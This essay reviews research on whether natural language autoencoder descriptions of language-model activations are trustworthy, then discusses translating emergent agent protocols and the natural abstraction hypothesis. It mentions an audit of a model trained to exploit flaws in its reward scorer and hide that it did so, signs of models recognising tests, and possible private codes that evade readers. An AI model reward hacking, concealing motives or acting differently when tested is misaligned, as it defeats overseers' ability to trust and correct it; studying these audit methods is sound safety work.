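Researchers could measure how readable reasoning text is without defining ordinary English. They would give the reasoning, without the answer, to people or to a model from before the reinforcement learning, and record how often these readers reach the same answer as the agent that wrote it. Since some readers could solve the problem themselves, others would try it for comparison with no reasoning, or with reasoning from a different problem.

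## Checking whether fluent English means what it says

A model's reasoning text helps it solve a problem, though people also read it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes English only to help people find out what is happening inside a language model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it to audit new models before release.

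As a language model processes a text, it represents each position as an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. An NLA consists of two further copies of the model. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of

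‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) the verbalizer's description of it, and R the reconstructor. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### A reconstruction game played in English

The verbalizer is a sender and the reconstructor a receiver. They play the same kind of game as the agents that Kharitonov and colleagues trained to redraw handwritten digits, but they start with English. Both copies first learn from another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and a KL penalty then keeps the descriptions close to that style. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that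 the training objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

Denamganaï points out that this game has no distractors. The verbalizer is rewarded if the reconstructor can rebuild one activation from its description, so the description never has to distinguish that activation from others. But people who use the descriptions to check on a model have to distinguish a true account of the model from a similar false one.

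### Two descriptions that trade places

A verbalizer might correctly write "the user asks about trademark law" for one activation and "the user asks about copyright law" for another. We could then change the verbalizer to swap the two sentences, and the reconstructor to swap them back before rebuilding the activations.

| True topic | Original description | Description after the swap | Similarity of rebuilt activation, before and after |
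|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark | "trademark law" | "copyright law" | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Copyright | "copyright law" | "trademark law" | 0.8 and 0.8 |

The average similarity stays at 0.85, but a person who uses the descriptions to decide which topic the user raised goes from always right to always wrong.

The general proof takes one line. If σ is any one-to-one relabelling of texts and σ⁻¹ undoes it, then

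(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

so every score that depends only on the activation that goes in and the one that comes out stays the same. Denamganaï also proves that a reader does exactly as well on the relabelled descriptions as someone who misunderstood the original ones in the corresponding way. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader learns anything true.

The proof does not show that trained NLAs swap their words. They start from English, and the KL penalty discourages swaps. Denamganaï grants that reconstruction and readability may go together in the NLAs that training actually produces, but cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner as evidence that an NLA can reconstruct well without being readable. Zhang and Turner started one NLA with implausible descriptions. After training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the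 standard NLA, although a language-model judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's.

A description can also mislead without any swap. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description that makes two claims: the activation responds to words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to rebuild the activation. If the second claim were instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

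Some evidence suggests that single claims matter little to reconstruction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from a publicly released NLA, reversed one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. According to Denamganaï, the reversal made a difference of at least 0.05 for only about 2% of the salient claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the rest, the opposite claim would have earned the verbalizer nearly the same reward.

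### Picking the true account from a lineup

Denamganaï tested what readers can learn from the released NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The test used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, the NLA produced one description of one activation near the end.

1. A language model read the conversation and wrote a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as the topic or what the user did.
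2. The same model wrote up to eight rivals by changing one or two claims. In one case, a "reality-shifting" adventure became a "time-traveling" one.
3. Filters removed rivals that might be true or that did not read naturally.
4. A reader received the NLA's description and had to find the true account among the rivals.

In an easier version, called identification, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. All the readers were models used in place of people. The main reader was a language-model judge from a different family than Qwen or Gemma.

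A reader's raw score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. But editing can leave traces, and a reader might spot the unedited sentence without knowing anything about the conversation. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with the description of a different conversation, and used the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

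With Qwen's descriptions, the judge scored 0.615 and its floor was 0.563, so the gain is 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. In a full lineup of nine accounts, these scores correspond to picking the true one 32% of the time with the right description and 22% with the wrong one. Random guessing would pick it 11% of the time.

| Reader | Evidence | Right conversation | True account against rivals | Same, true account paraphrased |
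|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen's descriptions | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Judge | Gemma's descriptions | 77% | 26% | 25% |
| Qwen's reconstructor | Qwen's descriptions | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma's reconstructor | Qwen's descriptions | 64% | 18% | 7% |
| Linear probe | Qwen's activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |
| Judge | Transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |

Denamganaï used a reconstructor as a reader by having it turn the description and each account into activations, then comparing the activations. When the true account was a paraphrase, the gains of both the reconstructor and the probe against rivals became indistinguishable from zero. Both readers had apparently been responding to the account's wording. The judge's small gain survived, so the descriptions do contain some information about individual claims.

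The near-perfect result with the transcript is partly a product of the test's setup, because a model given the same transcript helped filter the rivals. But a much smaller model, which only estimates whether one text follows from another and had no part in the filtering, still gained 63% from the transcript. The small model could not identify the conversation from Qwen's descriptions.

The judge's gain could be low even if the descriptions were true. A description might leave out the detail the rivals changed, and the judge would then have to guess. The activation may also have lacked that detail, since the probe read the activation directly and did little better. Auditors can read descriptions of many activations from one conversation, so a test with a single description is harder than a real audit.

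### Information that the description leaves out

A second experiment makes it easier to tell where the information was lost. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had caused the answer. In the control, the same hint pointed to the answer the model had given without it. The two transcripts look alike, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the hint caused the answer.

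The activation just before the answer did contain some of this information. Given one prompt of each kind, a linear probe correctly distinguished them 72 to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But no reader of the NLA descriptions gained more than 8%. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint.

Denamganaï chose this position because the probe worked best there for Qwen. At the end of the hint itself, Qwen's descriptions did repeat the hint's content, but they did so whether or not the hint changed the answer. A reader could tell from them that the model had seen a professor's opinion, but not whether it had affected the answer.

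### Looking for a private code

These failures may arise because the verbalizer and reconstructor share conventions that outsiders miss. Denamganaï tested this by swapping the reconstructors. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did as well against the rivals as Qwen's own, but on Gemma's descriptions it gained 12 points more than Qwen's did. Denamganaï concludes that Gemma's pair has private conventions and Qwen's does not, so such conventions cannot explain why both NLAs fail to pick out true accounts. Gemma's descriptions were also more informative to the outside judge than Qwen's, which would be surprising if a private code were the main problem.

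Even the evidence for conventions in Gemma's pair is mixed. Gemma is the larger model, so its reconstructor may be better at reading English. Adding the two comparisons would cancel a constant advantage of this kind. In total, the trained partners lead by 12 points with the original wording but trail by 23 with the paraphrase.

Another check is whether rewording the descriptions makes reconstruction worse. When an outside model reworded Qwen's descriptions without changing their meaning, this typically did only 2% as much damage to the reconstruction as substituting the description of another activation. About one rewrite in 20 did more than 25% as much damage as the substitution, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. Shuffling the words did 15% as much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into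 French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

The results of these tests are evidence against a code hidden in the choice or order of words. The tests could miss a consistent swap of meanings, because a paraphrase of "the user asks about copyright law" is still about copyright.

### What the developers can show

The developers' strongest evidence comes from an experiment that edited a description to change Claude's output, and it does not depend on reconstruction scores. Claude was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's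 activation. About half the time, Claude then ended its line with the new rhyme.

This test could expose swapped words. If the pair had been using "mouse" to mean rabbit, an edit based on ordinary English would have pushed the rhyme in the wrong direction. But the edit might have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers ran another test. They told Claude in a coded instruction that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Editing the description so that even numbers were penalised made Claude choose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but not that this makes the activation a belief about rewards. It could also represent the instruction itself, or a tendency towards a certain output.

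Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of the descriptions with an outside reader. The developers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They knew the motive and had another Claude model, which had not trained with the verbalizer, look for it. This auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and without access to the training data, compared with under 3% using other tools. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model being investigated, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the motive as well as on the activation.

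Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions' claims about a text's themes are more often true than their specific claims, and that claims which recur at neighbouring positions are more trustworthy. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other methods. These findings fit Denamganaï's results well, since a correct theme is often enough to identify a conversation but seldom enough to rule out another that differs in one detail.

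*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) comes closest to a reply from the developers' side. In its tests, Qwen3-8B usually inferred a writer's age group or native language better from NLA descriptions of a text than from the text itself. Denamganaï had proved that, for facts the transcript settles, a description cannot contain more information than the transcript. The two results are compatible because a description can make a fact easier for a weak reader to notice. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B.

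Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction does not always make descriptions more useful. After early training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written and less likely to name a plausible method behind a maths answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. The researchers then added a short final phase in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Vague claims are less likely to be false, so a translator rewarded only for avoiding errors can do well by saying very little.

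### Choosing the alternatives and the readers

A translator can apply the same test to an emergent protocol. A reader given the COCO translation that described a woman on a tennis court as a man would probably still pick the right photograph from ten random ones. If the choices were captions about a man and a woman on the same court, the reader would pick the wrong one. Shuffled translations give the baseline score, and paraphrasing the true caption shows whether readers are only matching words.

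The false alternatives should reflect mistakes that would matter to the translation's users. Anthropic reports that on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, NLAs showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested, against less than 1% of real conversations. This measure changed as the developers expected when they made prompts more realistic and when they adjusted the model's activations directly. Šekrst and Geld object that it would have changed in the same way if the activation only represented how artificial the prompt looked. A test of the translation should separate close alternatives such as "the model believes this is a test" and "the prompt looks artificial."

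The readers should not have trained with the sender, and they should be of more than one kind, since the judge and the small model extracted very different amounts of information from the same descriptions. They should also be able to answer that the text doesn't contain the answer. Denamganaï's readers had to choose an account every time, which makes it impossible to tell an omission from an error. Nobody has yet run these lineups with people.

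## What a successful or failed translation shows about shared categories

Some people hope to use translation to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that many different learners will arrive at largely the same categories. They take success in translating messages from agents that never learned human words as proof that the agents sort the world as we do, and failure as proof that they don't. Whether AI systems share our categories matters partly because people express their values in terms of their own high-level concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that an AI system therefore has to learn those concepts to follow those values.

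A translation can succeed even if the agents did not arrive at human categories by themselves, and it can fail even if they did.

### Where the human categories may have come from

The categories may have come from the agents' vision network. If that network was trained on photographs labelled by people, a symbol for dogs shows only that the agents kept a human distinction. Without such labels, the symbols used by Dessì and colleagues' best agents still matched human categories better than chance, but clusters made without any agents matched them equally well. This is some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which does not require the categories to come from a game. The evidence is weaker because people chose the photographs.

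The game can also supply the categories. Galke and colleagues list 15 experiments with neural agents, eight of which used symbolic input. In such games, an agent might receive "colour 2, shape 4" as separate numbers, so it does not have to discover that colour and shape are different properties. Games with photographs can have the same problem if people decide which pictures count as the same kind of target. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, point out that translating with labelled images relies on the images' class hierarchy, which for ImageNet is a human one.

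Some translators can produce only human categories. Belief matching can choose only from its list of phrases. A translator with a strong prior over English can write a plausible caption that depends little on the message, as when the method in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* described zebras as elephants.

### Two categories that agree on every training image

A translation can also fit every image in the log but name the wrong category. Suppose a sender uses symbol 4 for mugs and other symbols for plates, drinking glasses and napkins. We could translate symbol 4 as "mug" or as "thing with a handle".

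| Image | Handle | Ceramic | For drinking | Symbol 4 if it means "mug" | Symbol 4 if it means "thing with a handle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plate | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drinking glass | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Napkin | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frying pan (new) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the frying pan distinguishes the two translations. On the first four kinds of image, both have a purity of 100%, a probe for either concept is always right, and both phrases give a listener the same belief.

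Three yes-or-no properties have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to decide which combinations get symbol 4. The training images cover four combinations, and 2⁴ = 16 of these ways fit all four. Testing the frying pan cuts the number to eight, and each further combination halves it again. Setting aside some of the original photographs for testing does not help, because they show the same four combinations. The researcher has to look for images where the remaining translations differ on whether the sender will use symbol 4. Even after testing all eight combinations, the sender might be using a property that nobody listed.

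The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented an extreme case. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a speaker's word "green" might mean "grue", which applies to green things up to a certain time and to blue things afterwards. Before that time, no one can tell from what the speaker says which meaning is right.

### Quine's rabbit

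The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that some rival translations would pass every possible test. He imagined a translator among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit", then checks by pointing at more animals and asking "gavagai?" The speaker agrees when the animal is a rabbit and disagrees when it is an owl. But "undetached rabbit part" passes the same tests, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one.

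Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, a stronger claim than that the fact is hard to discover. He did not think this made translation impossible in practice. In passages collected in the course handout *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), he calls translation manuals better or worse rather than right or wrong, and judges them by how smoothly conversation goes.

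The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never fully determines a scientific theory either, and that nobody concludes there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because rival translation manuals would remain even after we had settled on a complete theory of the physical world. If he was right, full access to a network's weights would not determine which translation of its protocol is correct.

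Quine's argument matters less for whether agents group images as people do than for what they take the members of a group to be, such as whole animals or collections of parts. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" are both possible translations of "gavagai", and they put exactly the same scenes in the same group, so choosing between them doesn't change whether the agents' grouping matches ours. "Mug" and "thing with a handle" group images differently, so we can use photographs to tell them apart.

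### What narrows the options

More data helps if the language is rich enough, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for simple models of language. But their theory assumes that a correct translation exists, which Quine denies.

A translator who can interact with the speakers can ask more pointed questions. For example, the translator might touch the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai", since an ear is not a foot. Quine replied that the phrase translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works. Agents in most referential games have no such phrase, so researchers have to edit messages or images and watch what changes.

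Shared learning biases may contribute the most to successful translation. David Lewis argued that when several interpretations fit, the right one picks out the most natural property, so "green" means green and not grue. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before they hear it. Quine's translator also presumes that the speakers' minds are ["pretty much like our own"]. We cannot presume this of a neural network, because the translation was supposed to test it.

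Evidence suggests that agents and people have different biases. In human languages, common words tend to be short. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* describes senders that used the full length available, because longer messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart. The human pattern appeared once researchers penalised long messages and had receivers guess as early as possible. Adding such biases makes agents more like people, but the resemblance then comes partly from the researchers' design.

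### Coordinating without sharing interpretations

Even agents that interact with each other may not understand signals in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman et al., 2025), two agents play Lewis's signalling game from separate rooms. One sees whether the state is red or green and sends a signal, and the other opens or closes a switch. Neither knows which action is correct for which state, and the sender never sees what the receiver does. Both agents play both roles.

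Suppose that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. The agents can then settle into these habits:

| | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving A | On receiving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | Closes | Opens |
| Agent 2 | B | A | Opens | Closes |

When agent 1 sees red, it sends A and agent 2 correctly opens the switch. When agent 2 sees red, it sends B and agent 1 opens the switch. They win every round, yet agent 1 would have closed the switch if it had received A. If agent 1 assumed that agent 2 interprets A the same way, it would conclude that red calls for closing the switch.

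Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds each. By the end, the pairs earned the maximum reward, but the receiver did what the sender would have done in only 49% of rounds on average. The agents agreed almost always in some runs and almost never in about as many others.

The even split makes sense because each agent only has to receive in the way the other sends. Nothing links the protocol from agent 1 to agent 2 with the one from agent 2 to agent 1, so the two match by chance half the time. If a third agent also plays with both, each receiver has to understand two senders, which works only if those two send alike. Since this is true for every receiver, all three agents must use the same protocol.

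| Agents in the first 10,000 rounds | Receiver does what the sender would do | Change afterwards | Share of maximum reward after 10,000 more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 49% | A third agent joins | 80% |
| Three, all playing with each other | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 99% |
| Three, but two of them never meet | 50% | Those two also play together | 71% |

The pairs that had misunderstood each other mostly failed to adapt to the newcomer. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents that all interact with each other. They found the same result with three states and with unequal rewards.

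Both agents in this game distinguish red from green, so the experiment shows that they use signals differently rather than that they have different categories. The result also depends on the agents storing what they send separately from what they understand. People probably have more trouble keeping two opposite vocabularies. In 14 of the 15 experiments that Galke and colleagues list, agents never swap roles, so the sender cannot act on messages and we cannot compare its actions with the receiver's.

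The signal A would look meaningless to a translator if the log did not record who sent each message. If a person and an agent worked well together, that alone would not show that they meant the same thing by their signals.

### Why a translation can fail anyway

A failed translation may only mean that the translation method is weak. The method in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* got a lower BLEU score on Chinese captions than on the agents' messages, but this doesn't show that Chinese speakers lack a category such as "zebra". Researchers should therefore first check that a method works on a similar amount of text in a language whose meanings are known.

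The game may also never have rewarded agents for mentioning the category. Lazaridou and colleagues' two-symbol senders didn't need a word for "dog", although their vision network could distinguish dogs from cats. A researcher can test whether agents have a category they never mention by probing the sender's internal activations, or by changing the game so that mentioning the category increases the agents' reward.

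A third possibility is that the code divides the world more finely or more coarsely than our words do. Suppose the targets are small dogs, large dogs, small cats and large cats, all equally common, and we search the code for words meaning "dog" and "cat". The table scores four possible codes using the one-to-one matching of Carmeli and colleagues. The first two columns of numbers are conditional entropies, which measure how uncertain we are about one thing when we know the other.

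| The sender has a symbol for | Uncertainty about species, given the symbol | Uncertainty about the symbol, given the species | Matching score | What the method reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each species | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 | Perfect match |
| Each of the four kinds | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | Two symbols without a concept |
| All animals together | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 | An ambiguous symbol, and a species without a symbol |
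| Each size | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 | Two ambiguous symbols |

Three very different codes get the same score. The sender with four symbols distinguishes dogs from cats perfectly, and a translator only has to merge its symbols. The sender with one symbol conveys nothing about species. Only the last code divides the animals into groups that cut across our categories of dog and cat.

The real codes show that a translation's success can depend heavily on the channel. Carmeli and colleagues' senders with 18 and 50 symbols played the same game through different types of discrete channel. With 18 symbols, 62% of symbol uses were ambiguous and, by the method's measure, 55% of the concepts had no symbol. With 50, ambiguity fell to 25% and every concept had a symbol. The objects and their properties were the same, so the 18-symbol result is poor evidence that the agents could not distinguish the 50 concepts.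 Carmeli and colleagues attribute unmatched concepts to a channel that is too narrow or that the agents underuse.

### Lacking a word and lacking a concept

English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company, but English speakers can understand the explanation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use this example to argue for new words for machine concepts. A short word makes a concept easier to use and to combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat". But the lack of a single word does not show that people lack the concept. One of Dessì and colleagues' symbols seemed to stand for birds on branches, a familiar concept that English has no single word for.

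In other cases people do have to learn something new. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have, then taught them to four top grandmasters. Before the lessons, a translator would have found no chess term for these concepts, and it would have been fair to say that people lacked them, but that was no longer true once the grandmasters had learned them. However, Schut and colleagues had looked specifically for teachable concepts, so their success does not show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero represents.

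We can test for these differences with an emergent protocol. One group of people gets a phrase that translates a symbol, such as "birds on branches", and another gets only examples of images that do and do not trigger the symbol. Both groups then sort new photographs. If the phrase is enough for people to sort as the sender does, they already had the concept. If only the examples work, people may have lacked the concept, or they may have had it and lacked only a good description of it. If neither works, people may be unable to learn the category, or the examples may have been badly chosen.

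### When one agent's concepts can be calculated from another's

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be certain that another agent's concepts will be enough to express its own. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, or latents, which stand for the agent's concepts. There are three conditions:

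1. **Same predictions.** Alice and Bob give the same probability to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
2. **Mediation.** For someone who knows an agent's latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. This has to hold for both agents' latents.
3. **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets the second and third conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an example. If X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium, measuring either one gives the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one portion from the exact motion of the molecules in the other.

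The theorem assumes the first two conditions and shows that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also meets the third. "A function of" means that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could calculate the value of Alice's.

X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so it is information that they share. Because of mediation, everything X₁ and X₂ share passes through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the converse, suppose that any mediating latent Bob might use determines Alice's. Bob could use X₁ itself, since once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and therefore satisfies redundancy.

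The theorem guarantees translation only from Bob's latent to Alice's. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Either batch almost always reveals the majority in the other, so the majority is redundant. The coin's bias mediates between the batches, so by the theorem it should determine the majority, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remaining. But the majority does not determine the bias, since coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both give mostly heads. The theorem guarantees translation in both directions if Bob's latent is natural too.

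Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common quantity with certainty and are independent given that quantity. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the agents' predictions are identical. If their predictions differ, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* suggests that the agents could in principle settle the difference by experiment.

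Referential games do not meet these conditions. The agents learn to choose a picture without having to predict anything about the world, so there may be no predictions to compare with ours. The mediation condition also fails, because two halves of a photograph of a dog share lighting, background and breed, and neither a single symbol nor the word "dog" accounts for all of these.

Redundancy is the condition that games come closest to meeting. When the sender and receiver see different crops of a photograph, as in Dessì and colleagues' experiment, a useful symbol has to reflect something visible in both. If the sender would give either crop the same symbol, then by the first half of the proof, a description of everything the crops have in common would determine the symbol. This is a much weaker result than a single word determining it. A symbol for "brightly lit" would meet the condition,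 for example, but nobody could work it out from the word "dog". A symbol that the sender used for every image would also meet the condition, though it would carry no information about the images.

The theorem therefore helps predict which concepts would translate reliably, but it is not a result about the protocols researchers have studied. Wentworth and Lorell also say that even when natural latents exist, the agents still have to work out which words refer to them.

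### The case against convergence

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and expect this to remain true as models improve. They grant that the gap may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human performance, but argue that systems that surpass us will widen it. They also point to adversarial examples, in which an edit that looks meaningless to us, such as changing one word in a prompt, drastically alters a model's response.

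Such cases show that a model and a person can agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on unusual ones, as with the mugs and the frying pan. But they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. A system can also surpass us without having new concepts, by using familiar ones faster or more accurately.

On the other side, Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence is largely the default, citing networks that seem to contain human concepts and the success of merging separate networks. But many such networks learned from human text or photographs. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, most findings of similarity between people and language models can be explained by training on human data. Agents that start without language could provide a cleaner test, but the best attempt to translate several of their protocols gave no sign of convergence, since success on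 a photograph in one protocol did not predict success on it in another.

A different criticism is that messages may not name categories at all. Zubek and colleagues argue that the field took too narrow a view of communication when it began to treat meaning as a mapping from signals to objects. They count 138 uses of "coordination" and 11 of "information" in Lewis's *Convention*, but 7 and 358 in a 2010 book by Skyrms that builds on it. A beckoning gesture works by changing what someone does, and it would be odd to ask which class of objects it refers to. If an agent's message works the same way, a translator who looks for a category will either find none or find one that happens to correlate with the action, and neither result would show how the agents categorize the world.

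### What each result permits

| Result | What we may conclude | Control that would show more |
|---|---|---|
| Messages translate, but the vision network learned human labels | The agents kept some human distinctions | Use a network trained without labels, and compare the symbols with clusters made without agents |
| Messages translate, but people defined the attributes or the targets | The agents found labels for categories they were given | Give the agents unsorted images and let the game decide which differences matter |
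| The translations are fluent and plausible | The translator has learned what English looks like | Give it shuffled messages, and let it answer "no suitable phrase" |
| The translation fits new images of familiar kinds | The categories agree on those kinds of image | Choose images on which rival translations disagree |
| Agents, or a person and an agent, coordinate perfectly | Each responds suitably to the other's signals | Bring in a new partner, and compare how each one sends and receives |
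| The translation fails | This method did not work on this log | Try it on a language with known meanings and a similar amount of text |
| No message distinguishes a human category | The agents do not communicate it in this game | Probe the sender's activations, and reward the distinction |
| Only a long phrase fits, or none does | English has no short word for the category | See whether people can sort new images from the phrase, or from examples alone |
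| Translations of several separately trained protocols pass all these controls | The agents group the tested images much as people do | Repeat with different architectures and with images that people did not select |
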